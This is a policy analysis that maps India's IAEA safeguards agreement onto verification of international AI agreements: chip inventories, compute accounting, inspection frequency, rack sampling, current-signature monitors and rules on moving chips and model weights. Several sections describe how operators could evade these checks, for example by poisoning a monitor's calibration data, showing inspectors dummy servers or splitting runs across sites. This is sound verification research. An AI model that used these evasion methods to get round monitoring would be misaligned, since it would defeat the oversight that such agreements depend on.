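The operator of an Indian facility keeps accounting records of the nuclear material and operating records of what the plant did. It writes both in English and keeps them for at least two years. India proposes a record system for each facility, agrees on it with the Agency, and then sends the Agency routine reports based on the records. The accounting reports cover material received, transferred, used and still present. The operating reports describe how India has used the facility since the last report and, as far as possible, what it plans to do there before the next one.

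India reports on a reactor between two and twelve times a year, and on reprocessing and fuel plants every month. It must also report without delay any loss of material beyond normal operating losses, and the Agency may ask it to clarify any report.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, adapted the nuclear inventory into a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" on a data centre's chips, servers, memory, storage and networking equipment. Krawec rated its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand such a report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, wrote in its March 2026 *Summary* that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately with current technology. The two assessments are compatible,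 since counting chips is easy once inspectors have the authority to enter the building.

Some companies already keep such lists. Avellar and Grunewald noted that data centres approved under an American scheme for importing controlled chips must maintain inventory logs and report twice a year.

At an AI training site, the counterpart of an operating record is a run log, which shows which job used which chips, for how long and for whom. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) described how an inspector could use such logs for "compute accounting". The operator records everything its chips do, the inspector confirms that the entries are correct, and both then check whether the unexplained chip-hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

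Suppose a site has 100,000 H100 chips, which gives it 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified logs account for 66 million, 6 million are unexplained. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, the unexplained hours could have supplied about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 9 per cent of the 10²⁶ FLOP that brings a developer under California's law. That is too little for a violation in one month, but twelve such months would supply about 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a complete run. The inspectors would therefore have to carry the unexplained hours forward from month to month.

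A site of this size could also start and finish such a run between two monthly reports. To address this, operators could be required to declare large runs before they begin, much as India has to describe planned work.

### How often inspectors may come

The agreement measures nuclear material in effective kilograms, a unit that counts material for more the closer it is to use in a bomb. One kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the agreement multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, expressed as a fraction. A tonne at 4 per cent therefore counts as 1.6 effective kilograms (1,000 × 0.04²), and a tonne at 90 per cent counts as 810. Natural uranium counts for one ten-thousandth of its weight. Thorium, and depleted uranium with no more than 0.5 per cent uranium-235, count for half that, or one twenty-thousandth.

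Under paragraph 67, the limit on routine inspections of a reactor depends on the largest of three amounts, measured in this unit: the material in the reactor, the material that passes through it in a year, and the most fissile material it could produce in a year.

| Largest amount, in effective kilograms | Routine inspections allowed per year |
|---|---|
| Up to 1 | 0 |
| More than 1 and up to 5 | 1 |
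| More than 5 and up to 10 | 2 |
| Each further 5, up to 60 | 1 more |
| More than 60 | Right of access at all times |

Under paragraph 23, India may ask the Agency to exempt small quantities of material from safeguards: up to 1 kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium in total, 10 tonnes of natural uranium, 20 tonnes of depleted uranium and 20 tonnes of thorium. Each of the last three amounts equals one effective kilogram. The limits apply to the whole country, so India can't exempt more by spreading material over many buildings.

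Paragraph 24 exempts material from reactors that make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year or have less than 3 megawatts of thermal power. The reactors exempted for low power may total no more than 6 megawatts. The physicist Rajaraman estimated that India's plutonium-production reactors make about 0.9 grams of weapons-grade plutonium per megawatt-day. At that rate, reactors totaling 6 megawatts would produce about 2 kilograms a year if they ran all year. They would take about four years to produce 8 kilograms, which the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a first bomb.

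India's standard heavy-water power reactor, which generates about 220 megawatts of electricity, is far above these limits. Its core holds about 50 tonnes of natural uranium. When fresh, this fuel counts as only 5 effective kilograms, which would allow one inspection a year, but the plutonium it produces counts for much more. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India ratifies an additional protocol* (2014), ten heavy-water reactors were expected to be under safeguards by the end of that year, and eight of them are this size. Scaling the panel's estimate of plutonium production to a single 220-megawatt unit gives about 117 kilograms a year. This is almost twice the 60-kilogram limit, so inspectors have a right of access at all times.

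Rajaraman's production rate leads to the same conclusion. The reactor has a thermal power of roughly 750 megawatts, so at 0.9 grams per megawatt-day it could make about 246 kilograms a year if its operator ran it continuously for weapons material. Because the rule refers to maximum potential production, the higher figure may be the more appropriate one.

A right of access at all times lets the Agency inspect without the usual advance notice when effective safeguards require it. Paragraph 57 keeps the number and length of visits to the minimum, so inspectors aren't stationed at the reactor permanently. But under the agreement, inspection of a fuel or reprocessing plant above the 60-kilogram threshold is expected to be continuous.

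The table limits routine inspections by effective kilograms, which count plutonium by weight and ignore how well it suits bombs. CIRUS, the small research reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 test, could produce about 13 kilograms of it a year at full power. If India had listed CIRUS, the Agency could have made at most three routine inspections a year, even though the reactor's plutonium was better suited to bombs than a power reactor's normal output.

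An AI agreement could adapt the idea by basing inspectors' access on how quickly a site could do something the parties care about. A reactor at the 60-kilogram line makes 8 kilograms of plutonium in about 49 days. If the parties chose 10²⁶ FLOP as the corresponding quantity, a site would need about 59,000 H100-equivalents to reach it in the same time. Larger sites would be open to inspectors at all times. The comparison is rough, since nobody has shown that a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP is as dangerous as a bomb. AI also leaves less time to react, because a developer can use a finished model at once, whereas a government must still extract plutonium from spent fuel and build a weapon.

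The national ceiling on exemptions would be worth copying, because it would stop a state from avoiding inspection by splitting a large cluster into small sites. Scher and Thiergart warned that a large training run could be split across several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

### Counting chips during a visit

The IAEA makes an initial inspection to confirm that the builders followed the design it reviewed. At a new facility, this happens before operations start, if possible just before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction. During routine inspections, the IAEA may audit the records, measure and sample the nuclear material, test the instruments and check the plant's operations. It may also make a special inspection if a report warrants one or if something unforeseen requires immediate action. It must then explain the reasons and results to its Board. A special inspection covers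 only items already under the agreement, so the IAEA can't use one to inspect an excluded site.

Between visits, the Agency relies on seals and cameras, which it uses under separate technical arrangements agreed with India. For instance, if India puts natural uranium in a sealed store and promises to tell the Agency before removing any, the Agency may make only one routine inspection of the store each year.

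At an AI site, inspectors would begin by comparing the serial numbers on the chips with the operator's list. A recent American case shows why they should also check that the equipment works. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a 2026 indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly showed inspectors non-working copies of servers that had already left, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of them is accused of posing as an assistant from the facility's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommended checking staff identities, testing the equipment and examining the labels for tampering. A stronger test is to switch on a chip and have it identify itself with the secret cryptographic key stored inside it.

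Inspectors can test a random sample of racks instead of every one. Suppose the operator has misreported 5 per cent of the racks. Each rack chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of being correctly reported, so the chance that all 59 racks in a sample are correctly reported is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. Checking 59 racks therefore has a just over 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported rack. In general, this chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the misreported share and n is the number of racks checked.

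| Share of racks misreported | Racks to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of racks inspectors need to check hardly depends on the size of a large site, so sampling takes little work. With 72 chips in each rack, a site with 100,000 chips has about 1,390 racks, and 59 is a little over 4 per cent of that. But inspectors would probably miss a small discrepancy. If only five racks were false, 59 checks would find at least one of them about 20 per cent of the time.

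The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise a false rack when they see one. If they mistook good dummy servers for real ones half the time, 59 checks would have about a 78 per cent chance of success, and they would need 119 checks to reach 95 per cent. The inspectors must also choose the racks themselves, at the last moment, so that the operator has no time to move working servers into them.

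Inspectors could also sample chips by asking the owner to send them in. Avellar and Grunewald described "random return requests", in which the owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship a chip with a given serial number to a nearby American embassy or similar office. They argued that the burden would be small because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 per cent a year in one study of 1,056 chips. No government uses this method for export controls yet. An AI agreement would need a neutral place to receive the chips, since China is unlikely to send them to an American embassy.

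Inspectors could also check racks by video. Avellar and Grunewald suggested using encrypted cameras that watch one another, or having a staff member carry a camera and follow unexpected instructions, such as opening a particular rack. The instructions make it harder for the operator to substitute an AI-generated video. Paragraph 58 of the Indian text would be an obstacle because it forbids inspectors to direct a facility's staff to carry out any particular operation. That rule makes sense in a reactor, where a mistaken order could cause an accident. An AI agreement should give inspectors a limited right to have racks opened and test programs run.

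Chips can also help establish their own location. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. This can show that a chip has gone to another continent, but not which building it is in. Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

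A government with enough resources might extract a chip's key and use it to send false replies from elsewhere. MIRI noted that manufacturers didn't design current chips to withstand such an attack. Location checks are therefore more useful against smugglers than against a state determined to cheat.

American legislators have taken up the idea for exported chips. A House committee approved the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed periodic on-site audits and server-based location checks among the acceptable methods. By July the bill was expected to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026).

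### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors learn much less from an accurate chip count than from an accurate plutonium count. A weapons programme needs plutonium, and careful measurement has a chance of revealing that 8 kilograms are missing. But a chip used to train a forbidden model stays in its rack, so inspectors who find all 100,000 chips in place know how much computing the site could have done but not what the chips were used for.

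A site's power use is a first clue to AI training, because large training runs draw a lot of power for a long time, but so do other heavy computing jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists climate simulation and financial modelling as examples that power readings alone can't distinguish from AI training. According to the same paper, as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested automatic classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

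In such tests later in the year, Gargiulo and Kulp recognised training from a chip's electric current with 97 per cent accuracy, and Rahman and Tajdari reached 98 per cent with data from the chips' built-in sensors. Some disguises defeated the classifiers, however, and detection fell to 43 per cent in the worst case.

In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reversed the approach of teaching a program to recognise forbidden training. Kimpson recorded the current of a single Nvidia H200 chip while it was idle or serving users, and fitted a model that flags anything unlike those recordings, so the inspector doesn't have to guess how an operator might disguise training. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, including training hidden by five kinds of evasion. In a separate test,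 it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of ordinary service, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

These are good results for one chip running one small model, but a large site would multiply the false alarms. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours for each chip, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour. An inspectorate would have to combine the signals from many chips and investigate only the patterns that persist, an approach Kimpson didn't test.

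An operator can also corrupt the method at the start, because the inspector has to set the monitor's alarm level using recordings of permitted work on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson mixed 90 seconds of training into about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor completely missed the best-disguised training run. It raised no extra alarms to warn the inspector, and it still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have revealed the problem. Inspectors would need to watch the recordings being made and later test the monitor with well-disguised training of their own. They would also have to spread the recordings over several days, because a monitor set using a single day's recordings flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days.

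An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Kimpson compared it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation and may have an innocent explanation. Under paragraph 106 of the Indian agreement, the Agency likewise may not draw conclusions about an open question until India has had a chance to clarify it.

Inspectors can check declared training more directly by repeating part of it. The operator saves copies of the model at many points during the run, together with the data and code. The inspector picks some segments at random, reruns each from its saved starting point and compares the result with the next saved copy. The sampling arithmetic is the same as for racks. If the operator divides a run into 10,000 segments and falsifies 5 per cent of them, an inspector who repeats 59 has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false segment.

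For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, those 59 segments amount to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. A checking cluster of 1,000 H100s could repeat them in about 17 days. Catching an operator who falsified only 1 per cent of the segments would require repeating 299 segments, which would take about 87 days, so the parties would need a larger cluster or more time. The results may also differ slightly even when the operator is honest, because chips can add long series of numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Inspectors must allow for these differences without setting a tolerance so wide that an operator could hide cheating within it.

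Repeating segments of the declared run confirms that it took place as described. This check can't detect a second run on other chips in the same building, so inspectors still need the chip-hour accounts.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data that enters and leaves the site. Devices on every outside cable would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal what the data is. The inspector would keep the hashes and pick some at random to check. The operator, who keeps the data, would have to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check that it fits the declared work. According to the paper, 3,200 such challenges would detect misreporting of 0.1 per cent of the records with 96 per cent confidence.

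Cankaya and colleagues published a design for a device meant to stop a site's operator from getting a secretly trained model out unnoticed. The device wouldn't prevent anyone from training such a model inside the building, and it works only if inspectors also make sure that no other cable, radio link or storage disk leaves the site. They estimated that a few engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

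Proposals for AI agreements still rely mainly on the simpler methods. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections, which a party can demand when it suspects a breach, and five include tamper-proof cameras. Only three provide for repeating declared work. Koopmanschap and Barten expected all these methods together to be enough at monitored sites, because inspectors could cut the power if doubts remained. Cutting the power is technically a safe fallback, but a company would lose a great deal of money while its chips were off, so inspectors would be under pressure to accept weaker evidence.

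### Protecting models and trade secrets

The IAEA must take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. Its staff may share what they learn only with the Director General and colleagues who need it for their work. The IAEA may give its Board specific information about India only as far as its safeguards duties require. It may publish summary lists of the inspected items if the Board agrees. Publishing anything more also requires the consent of all the states directly concerned. A neighbour such as Pakistan therefore learns which reactors are on the list, but not what inspectors found at each one.

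AI inspectors would handle much more valuable information than nuclear inspectors do. A reactor's fuel records are of limited use to a competitor, but anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model. The training code and data could also reveal methods that took the developer years to work out. A promise of discretion like the one in the Indian agreement would probably not be enough, because a single dishonest inspector could do lasting damage.

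In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study from Oxford, Harack, Trager and colleagues called this conflict a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness needed to prove compliance makes a state less secure. They judged that states couldn't yet verify rules about the computations in data centres but could after about five years of serious effort. Their plan requires special monitoring hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and trust. The inspector's programs would run there on the operator's secret data, and only the result would come out.

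This resembles the Indian rule that lets the Agency read sensitive drawings without taking them away. However, both sides have to trust the computer that does the reading. One supplied by the operator might report a pass whatever the data showed, and one supplied by the inspector might leak the model. Cankaya and colleagues tried to avoid part of this problem by splitting the light in the optical fibre that carries the hashes. Both sides receive the same signal, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is reaching the inspector. But the later checks on the data behind the hashes still need a secure facility.

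Baker and colleagues were also concerned that monitoring could concentrate information and power in the hands of whoever runs it. They recommended vetting the devices thoroughly and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through them. Shared approval matters for chips that an inspector could also switch off remotely, because a state would be reluctant to install a monitoring system that a rival could use to shut down its economy's computers.

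### Remote monitoring and visits

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, which Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published through Uppsala University in June 2026, analyses how earlier arms control treaties arranged their inspections. It uses a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time and used inspectors from an international institution 5 per cent of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution about 47 per cent of the time.

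The institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The IAEA has cameras, seals and automatic data links at declared facilities, and the nuclear test ban's monitoring organisation plans a worldwide network of 337 stations and laboratories. States inspecting each other were more likely to send people. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left.

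From this record, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommended that an AI treaty rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with visits to the most important sites and further visits whenever the monitoring showed something unusual. The historical pattern supports the idea that a large organisation needs remote monitoring to cover many sites. It doesn't show that remote monitoring catches more cheats, because the database records what treaties provided for, not how many violations inspectors found. Most of those treaties also dealt with objects that a camera or sensor can recognise, such as missiles and nuclear material.

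Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledged that AI clusters are harder to judge and pointed to a staffing problem. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate would struggle to keep people who understand the technology, and those who left for better-paid jobs might take one company's secrets to another. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspectors would have to revise their procedures much more often than inspectors in nuclear or chemical arms control do.

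The most useful proposal is for unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have often been unwilling to demand one when the suspect had a powerful ally. Under India's agreement, the Agency can already decide on a special inspection of a listed facility after studying a report, without any state making an accusation. A fully automatic rule would be risky with present technology because it would produce too many false alarms. The parties could instead agree to a visit when two independent signals, such as power readings and network traffic, are inconsistent with the logs.

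Remote monitoring would also need many visits in its first years. Someone has to install and seal the sensors and watch the recordings of permitted work on several different days. In Kimpson's experiment, when the recordings left out one kind of permitted work, reading users' prompts, the monitor flagged every stretch of it. Inspectors would therefore have to return whenever an operator introduced a new kind of job, which may happen every week at a busy commercial site.

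## Controlling what moves between declared and excluded sites

India's listed and unlisted plants belong to one fuel cycle. Spent fuel from a listed reactor may go to a reprocessing plant that isn't on the list, and an unlisted reactor may burn uranium that a foreign supplier sold on condition of inspection. The 2009 agreement therefore has rules for material that moves between listed and unlisted plants, and for plants that handle inspected and uninspected material together.

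Under the agreement's text, as published by the IAEA, safeguards apply to material as well as buildings. They cover any material that a listed facility produces, processes or uses, and imported material if the supplier's terms require safeguards. They also cover the plutonium that forms in this material and any later generations of plutonium bred from it.

### Inspection that follows the material

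Under paragraph 11(f), an unlisted plant becomes subject to the agreement while it processes, uses or stores safeguarded material. For example, India alone decides whether to send spent fuel from a listed reactor to an unlisted reprocessing plant, but it must first notify the IAEA, supply the information inspectors need to plan their work, and give them a chance to review the plant's design. India may move the fuel only after the IAEA confirms that its arrangements are ready.

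A reprocessing plant under temporary safeguards has obligations only until the safeguarded material has gone, but a listed reactor stays under safeguards until India and the Agency jointly determine that it is no longer usable for relevant nuclear work. Temporary safeguards are also lighter because the number of inspections depends on how fast safeguarded fuel arrives, not on the plant's capacity. A plant could lawfully reprocess safeguarded fuel from January to March and fuel for weapons from April. The inspectors would know the plant's design by then, but they would have no right to return until the next delivery of safeguarded fuel.

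### Dividing the plutonium from a mixed reactor

Paragraph 25 covers an unlisted reactor that burns safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel together. The operator works out what share of the core's fissile isotopes, the ones that sustain a chain reaction, is in the safeguarded fuel. If the share is below 30 per cent, the same share of the new plutonium is safeguarded and the rest is exempt. If it is 30 per cent or more, all the new plutonium is safeguarded.

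The table applies this rule to one of India's standard 220-megawatt reactors, assuming that it makes about 117 kilograms of plutonium a year.

| Share of fissile isotopes in safeguarded fuel | Plutonium under safeguards (kg a year) | Exempt plutonium (kg a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.7 | 105.3 |
| 20% | 23.4 | 93.6 |
| 29% | 33.9 | 83.1 |
| 30% | 117 | 0 |

The proportional part of the rule has a physical basis. Most of the neutrons that turn uranium-238 into plutonium come from splitting fissile isotopes, so fuel that holds 20 per cent of the core's fissile isotopes accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the plutonium, wherever in the core that plutonium forms.

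The threshold gives an operator who wants uninspected plutonium a reason to keep safeguarded fuel just below 30 per cent of a core or to spread it across several reactors. Going from 29 to 30 per cent brings another 83 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards, roughly enough for ten bombs. Suppose India had enough safeguarded fuel for 60 per cent of one core. Loading it all into one reactor would keep 117 kilograms of plutonium under safeguards, while using it to fill 20 per cent of each of three cores would keep only about 70 kilograms under them.

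Paragraph 25 also sets the share of plutonium to be inspected without specifying which plutonium. Operators of heavy-water reactors can remove some of the fuel early, so plutonium from a single core can vary a good deal in how well it suits a bomb. If the inspected fifth consisted of the plutonium least suited to a bomb, the figures would still comply.

### Swapping one batch for another

Under paragraph 30(d), India can permanently remove nuclear material from safeguards by substituting other material, if the IAEA agrees. The substitute must contain at least as much fissile material by weight, with an allowance for processing losses. Its fissile share must also be "similar to or greater" than that of the material it replaces.

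Suppose India wanted to release 10 kilograms of plutonium that was 93 per cent fissile, and offered plutonium that was 70 per cent fissile in exchange. Handing over 13.3 kilograms would pass the weight test, since both batches would contain 9.3 kilograms of fissile isotopes. But 70 per cent isn't similar to 93 per cent in any ordinary sense, so the swap should fail the second test. An offer of about 10.3 kilograms at 90 per cent would be harder to judge, because the agreement doesn't define "similar".

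The substitute must be the same element, except that the Agency may accept plutonium in place of the uranium-235 in uranium enriched to no more than 5 per cent. This exception is unlikely to help a weapons programme, which would be giving up plutonium in exchange for ordinary reactor fuel.

Paragraph 27 allows temporary substitutions while spent fuel is away for reprocessing. India may use a substitute that meets the same two tests. For the plutonium in the fuel, it may instead substitute highly enriched uranium for up to six months. The uranium must be at least 90 per cent enriched and contain as much uranium-235 by weight as there is plutonium. To cover 20 kilograms of plutonium, India would need about 22 kilograms of 90 per cent enriched uranium, which is also a bomb material. When reprocessing ends or the six months run out, whichever comes first, the plutonium goes back under safeguards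 and India recovers the uranium.

### Mixed reprocessing and blending

An unlisted reprocessing plant may also handle safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel in the same campaign, the period between two wash-outs of its equipment. Under paragraph 84, India and the IAEA may agree that inspectors will watch only the fuel store until safeguarded fuel moves further into the plant. The operator must then measure the two kinds of material separately, as early as possible. If that can't be done, all material in the campaign comes under safeguards until it ends.

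India and the Agency then choose from the whole output the material that will stay under safeguards. If the fuel going in contained 60 kilograms of safeguarded plutonium and 40 kilograms of other plutonium, they would keep 60 kilograms under safeguards, less any losses the Agency accepts. As in paragraph 25, the text doesn't require the chosen plutonium to match the original in quality, but here the Agency has to agree to the choice, so it could insist on a fair selection.

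Under the blending rules in paragraphs 95 and 96, India must announce its blending programme far enough ahead for the Agency to check that the operator follows it. The whole blend stays under safeguards if the safeguarded part supplies at least 30 per cent of the fissile isotopes and blending raises the fissile share of the unsafeguarded part. Otherwise India can withdraw some of the blend from safeguards, in an amount that depends on quality as well as weight.

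Plutonium kept under safeguards must contain at least as many fissile atoms as the original safeguarded batch, and its quantity multiplied by the square of its fissile share must be at least as large as the same product for that batch. Suppose an operator blends 10 kilograms of safeguarded plutonium at 90 per cent fissile with 40 kilograms of unsafeguarded plutonium at 70 per cent. The 50-kilogram blend is 74 per cent fissile. For the original batch, the product is 10 × 0.90² = 8.1, so the operator must keep 8.1 ÷ 0.74², or 14.8 kilograms, of the blend under safeguards.

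India would get back 35.2 kilograms of slightly better plutonium for the 40 kilograms it put in, and its uninspected stock would lose about 2 kilograms of fissile isotopes. If India put in only 30 kilograms of the poorer plutonium, the safeguarded share would be exactly 30 per cent and India would get nothing back. These terms make blending a poor way to move plutonium out of safeguards.

A similar rule, based on effective kilograms, applies to uranium blends. An entire uranium-plutonium blend stays under safeguards until the operator separates the two.

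### Carlson's grey zone and Ramakumar's reply

John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office who also chaired an IAEA advisory group, is the best-known critic of these rules. In *India's Nuclear Safeguards*, Carlson (2018) argued that they create an "unverified grey zone between military and civilian material". The IAEA therefore can't establish that safeguarded material brings no benefit to India's military programme. According to a summary of the argument in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, India can move civilian plants in and out of safeguards, use civilian material in military plants and military material in civilian ones, and use both programmes together to get the most fissile material.

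In *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* (2015), Carlson compared India with the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Those states' safeguards agreements differ in how much they cover, but none allows safeguarded material in an unsafeguarded facility or unsafeguarded material in a safeguarded one. Carlson thought India's flexibility was especially troubling because India was still producing fissile material for weapons.

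K.L. Ramakumar, a retired Indian nuclear official, defended the rules without naming Carlson. He described paragraphs 11(f), 25, 30(d) and 96 as standard provisions of the older, item-specific safeguards system. India had concluded six earlier agreements, under which inspected and uninspected work had existed side by side since 1969. Every year the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items had stayed in peaceful use. Ramakumar found it "very intriguing" that the same provisions should now be a problem. The journal article *Critical Analysis of India's Safeguards Agreement INFCIRC/754* (2019) also argued that the negotiators had made sure India would gain no flexibility to use safeguarded items for unsafeguarded activities.

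Ramakumar's account of where the clauses came from rebuts any suggestion that India obtained them as a special favour, but it doesn't settle whether they work. A column in the Daily Times, another Pakistani newspaper, discussed Carlson's paper and conceded that similar clauses might also be out of date in the agreements of other countries outside the NPT, which would include Pakistan's. The clauses also matter more than they used to, because much more inspected material could now cross the boundary. Only six of the 14 reactors in India's 2006 offer were already under safeguards.

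The IAEA's clean findings on India are weak evidence on this point. The agency's yearly conclusion covers only items under safeguards, which no longer include plutonium exempted under paragraph 25. India could have used the exemption every year without affecting the conclusion. The 2019 article's claim that India has no flexibility is also hard to reconcile with paragraph 25, which can exempt 70 per cent or more of the plutonium from a reactor burning some safeguarded fuel.

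Paragraph 30(d) lets India replace safeguarded plutonium with other plutonium only if the two are similar, and the Agency can refuse any swap. Carlson's side therefore overstates the problem of substitution. The Daily Times column lists, as the first of three major problems, that India can substitute plutonium of lower isotopic quality, but the word "similar" leaves room only for small losses of quality.

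The complaint about mixing is stronger, and paragraph 25 is the clearest case because its exemption is automatic. If safeguarded fuel helped to run a reactor and India put the exempt plutonium into weapons, a supplier could argue that India had broken its promise to keep inspected items out of military use. But the IAEA would not account for the exempt plutonium or track where it went, so nobody would be checking that promise, and "grey zone" is a fair description.

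India's safeguards are stricter in some respects than those of the five recognised nuclear powers. The five keep inspected and uninspected facilities apart, but they can also withdraw material from safeguards altogether, whereas India has to replace what it takes out. Carlson acknowledged in 2015 that India can't reverse the listing of a facility and that the IAEA inspects every safeguarded facility there, but only a limited number in the five.

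The 2015 article describes what the rules permit and cites no case of India using them to make weapons material. India has little need to, since its unlisted reactors can produce plutonium using only uninspected domestic uranium. The grey zone therefore matters most to countries that sell India uranium and have promised their citizens that it won't help build bombs. Several suppliers want to track their material through the Indian fuel cycle. India has refused, saying that IAEA safeguards are enough, but the IAEA doesn't distinguish material by origin.

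Carlson reported a practical way around this for American fuel. The United States would supply only finished fuel assemblies for American-built reactors, and India would provide operating data from which American officials could calculate the plutonium produced. The material would stay in what Carlson called a "self-contained U.S. bubble", physically separate from other material, so no sharing formula would be needed.

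### Moving chips between sites

All of India's boundary rules rely on the fact that a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place at a time. The same is true of AI chips and the hours they run, so inspectors could account for these much as they account for plutonium. But a trained model or a research result can be in many places at once. Inspectors could make copying a model slower and riskier, but they could do very little to stop ideas from spreading.

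An AI agreement could apply the rule on transfers to chips almost unchanged. The owner of a declared site would announce each shipment and hold it until inspectors had made arrangements at the destination. If the chips were going to an excluded site, the owner would first have to place equivalent uninspected chips under inspection, so that the total capacity of the excluded sites stayed the same.

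Such a swap would need two tests, like the plutonium swap. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, does about a third as many operations per second as an H100, so roughly 32,000 A100s match the processing power of 10,000 H100s. But they would be a poor replacement for training a large model, because the developer would have to connect and power three times as many chips. The agreement should therefore compare the speed, memory and network connections of the individual chips as well as their total processing power.

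Old chips also need a rule. Safeguards on nuclear material end once the IAEA determines that the material has been consumed or that nobody could practicably recover it. Companies replace chips long before they stop working, and an army may still have a use for them. In the ten-site state described earlier, each site has 100,000 H100-equivalents and three sites are excluded. If one declared site renewed its hardware and sent the old chips to an excluded site, excluded capacity would rise from 300,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, while the inspected total would not fall. Inspectors should either watch the old chips being crushed or treat their removal as a transfer.

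Inspectors should also ask for the broken chips. At the annual failure rate of 0.45 per cent that Avellar and Grunewald cited, a site with 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year. An owner who reported 2,000 failures should be able to produce all 2,000 broken chips.

### Clusters that alternate between civilian and military work

A cluster could also open to inspectors during civilian work and close to them during military work, as in India's reprocessing campaigns. A proportional rule suits this case because computing time spent on one job can't be used for another. If a 100,000-chip cluster is closed to inspectors for 10 days in every 30, other governments can count it as an inspected site of about 67,000 chips and an excluded one of about 33,000.

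A cluster of this size needs about 29 days to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for frontier developers, so a military user could reach it in three closed periods. The agreement should therefore cap the closed hours over a year, because a monthly limit alone would let the user save its work and resume it each time the inspectors left.

India has to tell the IAEA in advance when certain fuel plants will handle safeguarded batches, so that inspectors can be there. The owner of a cluster could publish a similar timetable. Inspectors could also leave sealed electricity meters running while the site is closed to them. The readings would show how heavily the owner used the site but not what for, and a government might accept that level of disclosure.

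Switching a training site between civilian and military use would be harder to supervise than switching a reprocessing plant, where a wash-out removes the material left in the equipment. Clearing the memory and disks before each switch would protect military secrets when the inspectors came back, but the operator could still store a copy of the civilian model elsewhere and load it for military work after they left.

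Some owners would prefer to run civilian and military work at once. Paragraph 84 would put everything under inspection whenever the operator could not measure the two separately, and an army would almost certainly refuse to let foreign inspectors see its jobs. Giving the army its own hall would avoid the problem but would leave some military chips idle between jobs.

### Copying weights

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. It fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 27 minutes. The declared site keeps its own copy, so an inspector who checks the files there will find nothing missing.

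Proportional rules do not work for trained models. Suppose a declared site does 20 per cent of the computing for a model and an excluded site does the other 80 per cent. A rule copied from paragraph 25 would keep a fifth of the result under inspection. But a fifth of the weights is useless by itself, and the excluded site needs only one complete copy to have the whole model. Inspecting the declared site's copy would not limit what anyone did with the excluded site's copy.

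Substitution fails for a related reason. When India swaps 10 kilograms of plutonium for 10 equivalent kilograms, its uninspected stock stays the same size. If a state placed a second, equally capable model under inspection to release the first, it could keep a copy of the second, so the excluded site would gain a model without giving one up.

A logical rule would let inspectors follow the weights, as paragraph 11(f) lets them follow nuclear material. An excluded site that received a declared model would be open to inspection for as long as it held a copy. The IAEA can verify that a plant no longer contains safeguarded fuel, but nobody could verify that a large military network no longer contained a two-terabyte file. Inspections would therefore either never end or end on the state's unverified claim that it had deleted every copy.

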